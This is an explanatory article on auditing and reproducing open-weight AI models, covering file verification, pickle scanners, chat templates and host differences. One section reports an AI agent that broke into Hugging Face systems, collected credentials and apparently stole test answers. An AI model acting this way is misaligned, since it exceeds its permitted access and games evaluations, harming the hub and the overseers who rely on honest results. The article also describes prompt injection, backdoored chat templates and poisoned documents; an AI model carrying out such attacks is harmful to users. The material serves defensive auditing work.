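# Reproducibility studies and security audits of open-source AI models: methods and obstacles

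## What an open model release contains and what outsiders can check

Reproducibility studies and security audits are the two main ways outsiders test a developer's claims about an AI model it has released to the public. A reproducibility study tests whether other people can obtain a published result again. A security audit examines the model's files, its safeguards against giving harmful help, and any behaviour that someone may have planted in it. Both need a fixed copy of the model. Most people use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through an app or a paid connection to the developer's servers, where the developer can change or withdraw them at any time. Researchers who used Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code, had no copy of their own. Nearly a hundred papers had used it when OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would discontinue the model, as Blankvoort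 (2026) recounts in *The benefits of open-source AI*.

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, the developer of an open-weight model posts the trained numbers, and anyone with enough hardware can run them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, a model that comes close to the best American systems of that summer on many tests.

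### What is in the download

A copy of the repository that Moonshot AI published holds 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes, almost all of it weights. The other files take up little space, but the model doesn't run properly without them.

| Part | What it does when the model runs | In Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The numbers that the computer combines with the input to work out the next piece of text | 96 files, most of them about 17 GB |
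| Configuration | Lists the model's dimensions, so that software can assemble the weights correctly, and sets defaults for generating text | Two small files, 7 kB and 53 bytes |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), gives each a number, and turns the output back into text | A vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model takes in, with markers for who is speaking | No separate template; a 23 kB Python file does the job |
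| Model code | Handles whatever standard software cannot yet do, such as preparing images | Several Python files |
| Model card and technical report | Nothing at run time; they set out the results, the settings and the recommended use | A long README and a separate report |

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which only 104 billion are active on any one token. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through a few of many small sub-networks (here 16 out of 896). Its weights are also quantised, so each takes up fewer bits than usual. Moonshot uses roughly 4 bits per weight; at the more common 16, the model would fill about 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot trained the model for the 4-bit format during the later stages, so the 4-bit files are the original, and anyone who compresses them further is testing a slightly different model.

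Three more pieces of software come from outside the release. An inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, loads the weights and generates text. A harness gives the model benchmark questions and scores its answers. A scaffold is the set of tools, prompts and control loops that lets a model act as an agent, for instance by opening and editing files and running tests. Developers often call the scaffold an "agent harness", so model cards use "harness" in both senses.

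The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists GPT-4o as solving 23.2% of the 500 real software problems in *SWE-bench Verified* in one scaffold and 38.8% in another. But the scaffold sometimes makes little difference. On DeepSWE, a newer coding test, Kimi K3 scores 67.5 in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3 in a minimal public one.

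The small files in a release can also cause problems. Kimi K3's prompt format is written in Python code, and the usual way to use it is to turn on an option named "trust_remote_code", which lets Moonshot's code run on the user's machine. Software that expects an ordinary template can't find one. Within hours of the release, Unsloth, which repackages open models, posted a substitute. In a discussion on the repository page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a volunteer reported that this substitute produced different text from Moonshot's code whenever a conversation included tool declarations. The volunteer wrote another version and compared it with the original on 24,000 random conversations. The outputs matched byte for byte, apart from one documented limitation in how the new version handles certain tool calls. A second volunteer then ran it in a different engine, where it crashed on a tool result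 until a variable was renamed.

### Open-weight and fully open models

An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its data and training code are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. People use "open source" loosely for either. Moonshot AI's product page, *Kimi K3*, describes the model as both "open-weight" and "open source".

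Apertus 1.5, from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a current fully open model with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report releasing the weights, checkpoints from each stage, the datasets, the code that prepared the data and trained the model, and the evaluation harnesses used to score it. At launch, the Swiss AI Initiative promised in its model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, to release the technical report and intermediate checkpoints in "the coming weeks". It also directed users to a modified version of vLLM because the standard version did not yet support the model.

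Some releases fall in between. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released Prelude 9B on December 2, 2026 with weights, checkpoints, code and training logs. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the consortium is still preparing to release the data from the final training phase, about two trillion of the roughly ten trillion tokens. Outsiders can compare the model before and after that phase, but they can't yet rebuild it.

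Researchers can do quite a lot with the weights alone, according to the analysis in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026). A researcher using a closed model can't be sure that it hasn't changed since last month, can't separate it from the filters and hidden instructions around it, and usually sees only its text output. A downloaded copy doesn't change, runs without those filters and instructions, and exposes the probability of every possible next token and the model's internal activity. Researchers can therefore recompute scores, compare models, attack safeguards and alter the weights to see what happens.

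A model's weights are often not enough to find out where a behaviour came from. If benchmark questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorisation, and only someone with the data can check whether they were there. Checkpoints saved during training help researchers find out when a behaviour changed. The non-profit institute Ai2, which develops the fully open Olmo models, reports that independent researchers have used its releases to uncover unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning came from.

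The strongest open models come with the least material. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail open-weight ones, and Kimi K3 has forty times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model. Auditors who want the training data will therefore mostly be auditing models that fewer people worry about.

### Rerun, reproduction and replication

In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, and reported that it solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified at its highest reasoning setting. Outsiders cannot rerun that evaluation with the same files, scaffold and settings, because OpenAI disclosed neither the tools nor the scaffold.

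A reproduction means that another team obtains the reported result with the same model, task and method. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, had to work out the method first. Mavrin prompted the model without defining any tools, recorded which ones it tried to call anyway, and built those. Mavrin then used a new scaffold that passed messages in the format OpenAI had used in training. The model scored 60.4% (95% confidence interval 56.2% to 64.8%). I would not read much into how closely this matches OpenAI's figure, because the interval also fits a true score four points lower, and Mavrin retried runs that overflowed the model's context window, which OpenAI may or may not have done.

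A replication tests the same claim with different tasks, data or code. To test the claim that gpt-oss-20b can fix about three in five real software problems, a replication might use problems from other projects, or a scaffold that OpenAI did not help build. A public leaderboard did something close to the latter with the larger gpt-oss-120b, recording 26% with a generic scaffold, while OpenAI had published 62.4%. In the logs, the model made 860 calls to a file-editing tool that the scaffold did not define. Mavrin blames the scaffold for the gap, which is plausible, though the new scaffold's published results cover only the smaller model. The 26% is still useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, because it is roughly what they would get without the right tools.

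### What a security audit adds

In a security audit, outsiders systematically examine a model's files and safeguards, check for hidden behaviour, and report their findings in writing. A safeguard is anything meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, whether developers train it into the weights or add it outside the weights.

A benchmark run is narrower than an audit. It gives the model a fixed set of questions and produces a score that describes its typical performance on them. In red-teaming, people or programs search for failures by attacking the model with any method available. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without one proves little unless the attackers recorded what they tried. An audit may include both, but it also requires the examiners to decide beforehand what to examine and what counts as a failure, to inspect parts that no prompt can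 reach (such as the Python files in the download), and to report all their checks, including those that found nothing.

### Five kinds of claim

An auditor may have to test five kinds of claim: that the files are genuine and safe, that the score is real, that the training method caused the gain, that the safeguards hold, and that nothing is hidden in the weights. Evidence can settle some of these claims far more fully than others.

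Outsiders can easily check that a downloaded file is the one the developer released. They compute its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compare it with the hash the developer published. If the two match, the files are for all practical purposes identical, but the developer's original file could still be unsafe. To establish that it is safe, the weights must be in a format that cannot carry executable code, as Kimi K3's are, and someone must read every program that will run alongside them.

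Reproducing a reported score to within the margin of error confirms the score, but doesn't show that it reflects skill. The model may have trained on the test questions, so an auditor also wants results from a held-out benchmark, whose questions are unpublished and therefore unlikely to be in the training data.

Claims about training methods are much harder to check. Moonshot says Kimi K3's new design gives it about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2, but no test of the finished weights can confirm this. Checking it would require pairs of training runs that differ only in the design, repeated with several random starting points, and technical reports seldom include enough detail to set these up. Small, fully open models make such experiments affordable. Ai2's Olmicro suite, from November 2026, has five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters with a shared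 recipe, so researchers can start from a checkpoint and change one thing. Results at that size may not carry over to models with trillions of parameters.

Whether an open-weight model's safeguards hold depends on the attacker's methods and resources. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with the weights can switch off external filters, and that enough fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, can undo any model's safeguards. A testable claim therefore has to specify what the attacker can do, such as use only prompts or run a certain amount of fine-tuning. Testers can then measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted.

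Nobody can fully verify that a model contains nothing hidden. A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and there are far too many possible triggers to try. A search that finds no backdoors is some evidence that there are none, but only if the same search reliably catches backdoors that the auditors planted themselves. Harmful behaviour can also come from someone other than the original developer, since open models often pass through several rounds of modification and redistribution, and Casper and colleagues note that any party along the way can introduce it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, also told Scientific American that such models might "phone home" with users' data. Weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but the code shipped with them can, and so can an agent with internet access, so inspecting the files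 addresses part of that concern.

### Who does the checking

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute want to know how much dangerous help a model can give and how little effort it takes to get it. They have reason to work quickly, because no one can recall weights once people have copied them. Academic groups mostly want to know whether a result supports a general conclusion about language models. Non-profits do both kinds of work. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety both have researchers among Casper's co-authors, while Ai2 builds models for others to study. Security firms check whether a client can install a model without letting in malicious code or leaking data.

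Hobbyists usually want to get a model working on their own machines, and they learn a lot about it in the process. Mavrin's study starts from the problem of choosing a coding model for a consumer graphics card. The volunteer who rewrote Kimi K3's template noticed that Moonshot's code drops, without warning, any message labelled "developer", a label that OpenAI now prefers for instructions in its interface. An auditor who used that label for safety instructions would unknowingly test the model without them.

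## Checking the downloaded files for tampering and malicious code

An auditor checks the files before testing the model, because a malicious file can take over a computer as soon as a program loads it. The auditor first establishes exactly which files arrived and who published them, then finds everything in the download that can run as a program, which sometimes includes the weights.

### Fixing the version and comparing hashes

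People usually download open-weight models from Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. Each model there has a repository, and its owner can replace any file after release. The label "main" normally points to the newest version, so two teams that download "main" a week apart may unknowingly get different chat templates or even different weights.

To avoid this, an auditor requests one exact version by its commit hash, a 40-character identifier. The hash goes after the "--revision" option in the download command, as described in Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*. Someone who has already downloaded "main" can still find the hash on their disk. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the download software writes the hash to a small text file and puts the model's files in a folder named after the hash.

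Next, the auditor compares hashes with the command "hf cache verify", which checks each local file against its checksum on the Hub, Hugging Face's hosting site. If any file differs, the command lists the mismatches and exits with an error code. Missing or extra files only produce a warning unless the user adds the options "--fail-on-missing-files" and "--fail-on-extra-files". Auditors should add both, since an extra Python file can do as much harm as an altered one.

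The Hub identifies large files by SHA-256, a modern hash algorithm, but identifies small files, including the model code and configuration, by SHA-1. Researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Computing a SHA-256 hash for every file and keeping the list takes little effort.

A file that matches the Hub's checksum wasn't corrupted during download or changed by a mirror site. However, the check can't detect an intruder who replaced the file on the Hub, because the Hub would then show the replacement's checksum. To detect a replaced file, the auditor needs a checksum from another source, such as the developer's website or another team's earlier download.

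### What a signature adds

A digital signature links the hashes to a publisher. The developer signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way of doing this for models. The developer lists every file in the release with its hash, then signs the list. One signature can therefore cover the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, so verification fails if someone swaps the tokenizer, even if the weights are untouched.

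The auditor has to know whose signature to expect. The standard accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, which anyone can create, so a valid signature from an unknown key proves very little. Taking the public key from the same page as the model is only slightly safer, because an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace the key too.

Google (2025), which helped build the signing software, says the software is meant to let users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. A valid signature, like a matching hash, doesn't show that the original model was safe.

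Some hubs have started to use signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, says it has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Automatic signing is convenient for developers, but it would presumably also sign anything uploaded from a stolen account. If a release has no signature, the auditor should record that and rely on the hashes.

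### Weight files that can run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Python follows these instructions when it loads the file, and some of them can import a function from the user's machine and call it with values from the file. Ordinary model files use this to reassemble the parts of a network. A malicious file can use it to run a system command during loading, before the user has typed a prompt.

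Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, contains no instructions for the loading program to execute. The file consists of blocks of numbers and a header that gives each block's name, type, shape and position. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* reports that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after the software library that most pickled models come from.

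Kimi K3 uses safetensors, but pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). Their publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of the files was downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

An auditor can often avoid the pickle file. The repository for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has both a safetensors file and a PyTorch file, each 548.1 MB, and the download command can fetch only the files that match a given pattern. If pickle is the only option, the auditor can use PyTorch's restricted loader, which allows only a fixed list of functions. However, restricted loaders also reject some harmless files. In one test that Qin and colleagues cite, a loader named PickleBall failed to load 51 of 252 harmless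 models.

### What the scanners catch and miss

A scanner inspects a pickle file without loading it and reports anything that looks dangerous. Hugging Face runs one, PickleScan, on the files it hosts. Among the popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 files labelled "safe", 2,998 labelled "caution" and 21 labelled "unsafe". They checked the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all were harmless. Another 685 pickle files had no valid scan result. Those were harmless too, but a user who saw no warning on them might well have assumed that a scanner had cleared them. The team did not check the "safe" files by hand, so the study does not measure how many malicious files the Hub lets through.

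To measure how often scanners miss malicious files, the team assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious files and scanned them with three existing tools and its own, DITTO.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it passed | Seconds per file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
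| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The two error columns leave out files that a scanner failed to open, which makes the older tools look better than they are. ModelScan passed 7 malicious files as safe, and its 8.4% error rate implies that it opened about 83 of the 92. Counting the files it couldn't open, it missed 16, or about one in six. PickleScan's zero also leaves out files it couldn't open. All three older scanners failed to open seven malicious files that were packaged so that machine-learning software could find the pickle data but a scanner couldn't.

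The false alarms occur because the older scanners mostly judge a file by the names of the functions it imports, and harmless files and attacks can use the same functions. Most of the 21 files labelled "unsafe" were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. They use "getattr", a standard Python function, to look up parts of the network, and attackers can use it too. Judging by names can also miss attacks. Qin and colleagues built two test files that change what a harmless-looking reference points to partway through loading. ModelScan scanned both and reported nothing. PickleScan raised an alarm, but only because it didn't recognise one of the imports.

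DITTO runs the file's instructions but skips the risky ones, records the steps that lead up to each of them, and uses a language model to check whether those steps look like normal loading. Its results depend heavily on the language model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it caught all 92 malicious files, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it also raised no false alarms. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24, which Qin and colleagues describe as obvious demonstrations that do no real damage. The same team built the scanner and the test set, so I expect somewhat worse results on new attacks. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model, and the team has tested this only preliminarily.

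An auditor can reasonably treat either a warning or a missing scan result as a reason to inspect the file. A clean result is weak evidence that the file is safe, and it covers only code that runs when the file is loaded. A file scanner can't distinguish a backdoor stored in the weights from ordinary weights.

### Custom code and chat templates

A repository can contain programs even when its weights are in safetensors, as Kimi K3's does. Turning on "trust_remote_code" lets the repository's Python files run with the same access to the computer as the user has. If the auditor hasn't pinned the version, a later run may download newer code that the auditor hasn't read.

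Someone therefore has to read the files and look for code that opens a network connection, reads passwords, starts other programs or downloads more code. Model code rarely needs to do any of this for its normal work, such as doing arithmetic, handling images and arranging text. Because a reader can miss things, the first run should be in an isolated container with no internet access and no credentials.

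Chat templates need the same attention. Most are programs in Jinja2, a general templating language with conditions and loops, and the inference engine runs them every time someone uses the model. In GGUF, a popular format for quantised models, the weights are plain data, as in safetensors, but the same file also contains the template. The original developers usually release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the GGUF copies, so the person who packaged the template often has no connection to the people who trained the model.

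*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) reported that maliciously altered chat templates had passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face. A template can also attack the computer directly if the engine runs it without restrictions. Developers of one widely used engine had to deal with such a flaw in 2024, so the auditor should check that the engine is up to date.

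The best check is to extract the template and compare it, character by character, with the developer's version at the pinned release. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them, so most copies should match one that somebody has already examined. A difference isn't proof of an attack, as Unsloth's substitute template for Kimi K3 shows, but someone should be able to explain every changed line.

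### Auditing the software around the model

Even if the model files are clean, the inference engine, agent framework and training tools can have security flaws. In late 2024 the security firm Ada Logics began auditing 25 widely used open-source AI projects. It worked with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) and with Alpha-Omega, which paid for the audit. The projects included the inference programs llama.cpp and Ollama, the agent framework LangChain, and the library that reads safetensors files.

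Korczynski and Korczynski chose projects by popularity, activity and relevance to AI development, and did not coordinate with the maintainers beforehand. They looked at how each project handles code changes, outside software and vulnerability reports, then spent four hours reading its code. They reported the flaws privately to the maintainers and did not publish which project had which flaws.

A hundred hours of reading turned up ten flaws specific to AI, of three kinds:

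- **Prompt injection.** One application pasted users' messages into a longer text, with markers to show who was speaking, and didn't remove those markers from the messages. A user could type the markers and forge an instruction from the system.
- **Unverified data.** Two applications fetched data from outside, for training or for the model to read, without checking that it was the data they expected. Anyone who took over the source could have replaced it.
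- **Attacker-controlled hallucination.** In an application for asking questions about uploaded documents, the auditors used a planted file to make the model give harmful health advice and ignore the other files. They could not trace this to any particular line of code, and they know of no mechanism that reliably prevents it.

Ordinary security problems were more widespread. Twenty of the projects relied on outside software with known vulnerabilities, and five of those had a hundred or more such dependencies, though in a few cases most of these were in example code. Nineteen ran no automated security analysis of their code. None of the 25 projects checked the signatures, checksums or origin of what they downloaded, so signing a model gave no protection in these programs.

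Thirteen projects had vulnerabilities published in the previous two years. The auditors looked for signs of earlier security work on the other twelve and found none, which suggests that projects without published vulnerabilities often haven't been checked. The auditors also spent very little time on each project, only four hours. In one project they added fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. It has since found nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 of them relevant to security. The figures for each project are now about two years old, so an auditor should check the current state of whichever programs will run the model.

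### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The hub itself can also be broken into. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reports that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of the company's production systems. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processes datasets, collected credentials, and moved on to several internal clusters over a weekend. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets.

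The company reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications it hosts). It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images, which it said it had "verified clean".

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a later account from Hugging Face that traces the agent to OpenAI, which had been testing its ability to exploit software flaws. The agent apparently broke in to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of its actions, from July 9 to July 13. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the test, and no other public models or datasets were affected. One of the agent's two ways in was a template in Jinja2, the language that chat templates use.

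I see no reason to doubt this account, but an auditor who kept SHA-256 hashes from before July 9 can download the same version again and compare hashes instead of relying on it. Checking only against the Hub's current checksums would be weaker, because an intruder with enough access could have changed those too.

The incident also suggests that commercial language models' safety filters may block requests to analyse suspicious files. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

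### Checklist

| Check | What to record | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pin the version | Repository name, full commit hash, date of download | The notes say only "main", or the local folder has a different commit hash |
| Compare hashes | SHA-256 of every file, and where the reference hashes came from | A mismatch, a missing file or an extra one |
| Verify the signature | Signer's identity and how the auditor confirmed it, or "no signature" | Verification fails, or the signer is not the developer |
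| Check the weight format | Format of each file that the software will load | The software loads a pickle file, or the restricted loader refuses one |
| Scan any pickle files | Scanner, version and full output | A warning that nobody can explain, or no result |
| Read the custom code | Who read which files, and at which commit | Network access, use of credentials, or commands unrelated to running the model |
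| Compare the chat template | The template's hash and any differences from the developer's | A changed line that nobody can explain |
| Check the surrounding software | Name and exact version of each program | A known vulnerability in that version |

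## Running the model the way its developer runs it

Even with genuine files, a model may not perform as its developer reported. Two servers running identical weights can produce clearly different scores because each operator chooses the inference engine, number format, prompt format and length limits. If an auditor gets one of these settings wrong, the scores reflect that mistake as well as the model's performance.

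### How much hosting companies differ

Many companies host open-weight models and sell access through an API, which lets a program send text and receive the model's answer. In August 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b at eleven of these hosts. It ran the 2025 AIME, a 30-question American mathematics contest, 32 times per host at the "high" reasoning setting. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported median scores ranging from 36.7% (11 questions right) to 93.3% (28 right).

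CompactifAI scored worst, probably because it sells heavily compressed models. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because, as Lucas Pickup of Microsoft confirmed, it had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting and ran every request at "medium". Microsoft fixed this, and by August 20 Azure had reached 93.3%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a broader comparison a year later. It covers tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents, and gives each host's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy the firm gets by running the official weights itself. The last column of the table shows the firm's figures for late November 2026, from *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

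| Host of gpt-oss-120b | AIME, first run | AIME, August 20, 2025 | Share of reference accuracy, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nebius | 93.3% | 93.3% | 102% |
| DeepInfra | 93.3% | 93.3% | 98% |
| Novita | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Fireworks | 93.3% | 93.3% | not listed |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
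| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

Together AI tied for first on mathematics but reached only 81% on the broader index, while Amazon was near the bottom on mathematics and reached 104% on the index. The tests differ too much to show whether either host got better or worse, but a host that does well on mathematics can still have trouble with tool calls or long documents. A figure above 100% may be due to chance, or may mean that the developer's own set-up isn't perfect.

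Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer and much larger model, matched the reference within the margin of error, so large gaps aren't inevitable.

### Where the differences come from

Numerical precision is the most obvious cause, because a host can save memory by quantising the weights further than the developer did, and heavy compression reduces accuracy. But "4-bit" or "8-bit" doesn't fully describe a set-up, since different parts can use different formats. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the firm's reference copy of Kimi K3 has 4-bit weights in the routed experts and 16-bit weights in most other parts. The engine's cache of earlier text also has its own format, which is 16-bit in the firm's copy of gpt-oss-120b and 8-bit in its copy of GLM-5.3.

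Azure's engine was out of date, but a brand-new one can also have bugs. To run Meta's Muse Spark Open, Artificial Analysis needed a development version of SGLang and a separate fix to the code that reads the model's tool calls.

A wrong chat template gives the model conversations in a format it wasn't trained on. Errors can also occur when the engine processes the model's output, because it has to recognise a tool call in the text and convert it into a form other programs can use. On the tool-calling test, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. Artificial Analysis attributes the difference to how hosts parse and format the calls. From the score alone, the model appears to be bad at using tools.

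Dropped reasoning text is easy to overlook. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some need it kept in the conversation history on later turns. A program that sends back only the final answers leaves it out. An auditor should therefore inspect the exact text the model receives on the third or fourth turn of a conversation, as well as the first.

Sampling settings control how the engine uses the model's probabilities to pick each token. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and at a temperature of 0 the engine always picks the most likely one. The top-p setting excludes the least likely tokens. Hosts may also add a system prompt or penalise words that have already appeared. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that hosts usually don't document these choices. The team had earlier found that even a model developer's own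 API applied a penalty for repeated words.

A host may also cap the length of the input or output. On GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored no more than half the reference score on the hard academic questions, because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. The lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced roughly half as many tokens as the reference. Counting tokens is therefore an easy check that can reveal a problem even when the auditor has no reference score.

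### Moonshot's test for hosts

Moonshot AI has had to deal with most of these faults. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* explains that the company first built a checker for Kimi K2 because the model's performance varied between hosts. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, users kept reporting odd benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these users had chosen the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot changed its API to enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, and to check that customers send the reasoning text back.

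On one benchmark, Moonshot saw a large difference between the results from its own API and another company's. It then tested more hosts and found that such differences were widespread. With Kimi K2.6, it released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six checks.

| Check | Fault it exposes | Score on Moonshot's own API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-verification | The host doesn't enforce the required sampling settings | A host must pass before going on |
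| OCRBench | Broken image handling (takes five minutes) | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Errors in preparing different kinds of image | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, average of 32 runs | Cache bugs and quantisation damage that appear only in long answers | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Tool calls at the wrong moment or in the wrong format | Compared with the API's own calls |
| SWE-bench | Faults that appear only in full coding tasks | Not released, because it needs a sandbox |

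Moonshot publishes the settings with the scores. The AIME run, for example, allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer. The full sequence took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 processors each.

The verifier measures agreement with Moonshot's API, so it can't show whether that API runs the released weights. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and treat them differently, a tactic that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) attributes to earlier research on evading audits. The verifier is much better suited to catching honest mistakes, including the auditor's own, than deliberate cheating.

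### CAISI's calibration step

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, runs open-weight models itself when it tests them, rather than going through a host. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It used the developer's recommended context length, output limit, temperature, top-p, system prompt and reasoning effort, and kept the reasoning text between turns. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on the 2026 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If the scores had not matched, CAISI would have known to check its own set-up for mistakes before drawing conclusions about the model.

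GLM-5.2 comes in a 16-bit and an 8-bit version (FP8). CAISI chose FP8 because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. The matching scores also gave CAISI some assurance that the smaller format had not lowered performance much.

For its own mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from the model's developer, Z.ai, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure. Without this prompt, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower. The five models CAISI compared were never more than four points apart on these tests, so omitting the prompt would have moved GLM-5.2 from level with the others to clearly last.

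Reproducing a score on GPQA-Diamond rules out only fairly large errors. CAISI measured 91.4% with a standard error of 2 points, so a fault that lowered the score by two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The benchmark also involves no tool calls. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', and it thinks this is probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. An auditor who plans to test a model as an agent should therefore try to reproduce a published agent score too. For DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, CAISI reproduced only the GPQA-Diamond score.

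People can calibrate a small model on a home computer. Willison, in *TIL*, used a laptop to run OpenAI's published check for gpt-oss-20b, asking 30 AIME questions eight times each. The run took about three and a half hours, and the default context limit was too short.

### Why identical requests get different answers

A correctly configured server can still answer the same request differently from one hour to the next, even at a temperature of 0, because of the way computers add numbers.

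Models compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of summing 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ first gives a total of 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1.

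In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example with less extreme numbers. They add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to round it up. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

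A model computes many long sums for every token, and the order of the additions depends partly on how busy the server is. The engine processes requests that arrive together as one batch. GPU programs called kernels divide each sum among the GPU's cores in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. A larger batch can change how the sums are divided, and therefore how the results are rounded.

Yuan and colleagues blame the timing of parallel threads instead. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation and has good evidence. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. The results of the usual kernels for generating text don't depend on which core finishes first. This is encouraging because an engine can be designed to cope with changing batch sizes.

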